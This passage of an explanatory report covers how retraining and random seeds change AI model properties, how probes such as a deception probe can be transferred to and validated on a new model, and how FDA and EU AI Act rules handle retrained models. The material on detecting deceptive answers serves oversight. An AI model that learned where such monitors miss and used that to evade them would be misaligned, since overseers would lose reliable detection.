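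Small models predict a large model's loss better than its other properties. According to Biderman and colleagues, developers can predict a large model's final loss reasonably well from its size and computing budget, and researchers have had some success predicting benchmark scores. Predicting which passages a large model will memorize has been harder. Partly trained checkpoints of the large model predicted this better than smaller, fully trained models did, but still not well enough. A developer may therefore learn more from a checkpoint of the large model than from training more small ones, unless the property being predicted emerges late in training.

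A developer can also use an alignment map to transfer a probe or circuit to the new model, then validate it there. Fitting a rotation takes little compute, and it was enough to make Chang and colleagues' refusal directions work in another run. The method fails if the new model uses a different mechanism, or if the text used to fit the map rarely activates the relevant directions. Both problems could affect a deception probe.

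Validation requires labelled examples from the new model. If a transferred probe detects 59 out of 59 randomly chosen deceptive answers, its miss rate on answers of that kind is at most 5%, by the same formula as before. The developer must also check how often the probe raises false alarms. With enough labelled examples, training a new probe may be just as easy as transferring the old one. The map is more useful for circuits, which can take much longer to find and understand than to test.

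Any claim about the new model's behavior requires fresh tests. Small runs can show how much results usually vary and which results deserve the most attention. An alignment map makes it easier to find a mechanism again, but researchers still have to test that mechanism in the new model.

### The case for studying training itself

Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of AI must study how training produces a model's behavior. Their title refers to the film industry's habit of leaving mistakes for editors to fix after shooting, which they compare to developers patching unwanted behavior in finished models without asking why it arose. An explanation of the training process could apply to every model it produces, even if an explanation of one model's weights applies to no other.

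One proposal is to measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the last. Researchers should be able to predict a property of a model before training ends, change the course of training when it is going wrong, and design a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. Prediction is already routine for loss, but not for bias or safety.

Neurons that respond to only one class of image, for example, seemed to offer an easy way to understand image classifiers. Later studies found that they harmed performance and were left over from an early stage of training. Researchers who looked only at finished models could easily have mistaken them for an important part of how the classifiers work.

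One objection is that training is too complex and random for a useful theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes and still produce good statistical predictions. Another objection is that developers need to reduce harm now and cannot wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, and want research on training to supplement them.

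The argument is strongest for claims about procedures. A statistical theory of training would predict how often a property appears, but a developer would still have to check whether a particular model has it. Biderman and colleagues themselves cite evidence that even high-level mechanisms can vary between runs and lead to different behavior in unusual cases.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI medical devices plan for retraining. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their effects might be. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

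The FDA's guidance of December 2024, an earlier edition, makes nonbinding recommendations for retraining. The manufacturer's plan should state what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, and how test data will be kept separate from training data. The manufacturer should test each modified device against both the original and the latest version, using acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If the criteria allowed each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lose ten points while each passed its comparison with the previous version.

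If a change fails these tests for reasons connected with the plan, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. Without this rule, a manufacturer could keep trying new seeds until one passed by luck. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of 14 independent attempts will pass about half the time. A manufacturer that does not follow its plan will probably need a new submission. The FDA approves the procedure in advance but still expects tests of every set of weights.

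The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and robustness. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

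It is not always clear whether retraining meets this definition. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes a company that regularly retrains a hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how well the tool works for different demographic groups. The paper treats this case as ambiguous. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

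The definition does not depend on whether the data changed, so a new seed alone could count if it affected compliance and the initial assessment had not covered it. Accuracy would be a poor guide to whether compliance was affected, since Le and Cao's networks had nearly the same accuracy but differed widely in verified robustness. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, is broader and covers changes that "may affect" compliance. Under that wording, almost any unplanned retraining run could require a new assessment.

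Providers can reduce the uncertainty by including retraining in the initial assessment. Article 43 also explicitly exempts planned changes in systems that continue to learn after release. CERRE explains that even when a new assessment is necessary, the EU's general guide to product rules does not require manufacturers to repeat tests of aspects that the modification did not affect. After a new pretraining run, however, it would be hard to show that any aspect of behavior was unaffected without testing it.

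A retrained model can also cause problems in other systems. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses one AI system to estimate the risks of surgery and another to watch for complications afterward. The second system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first system's risk scores. If the provider retrains the first on data from new patients, the second may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

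These EU rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Its final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. It does not change the rule on substantial modification. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will come under the Act only if their designs change significantly afterward, so their providers will have to decide whether retraining is such a change.

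General-purpose models have no initial conformity assessment to use as a baseline. For those that pose systemic risks, the EU's code of practice calls for a risk assessment before a developer releases a new model or significantly updates an existing one, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A developer would therefore have to assess a newly pretrained model, but must judge whether a fine-tuned update is significant enough to require an assessment. Fraser and colleagues found that changing only the fine-tuning seed can change how many unsafe requests a model fulfills, so the amount of retraining is an unreliable guide to whether an update is significant.
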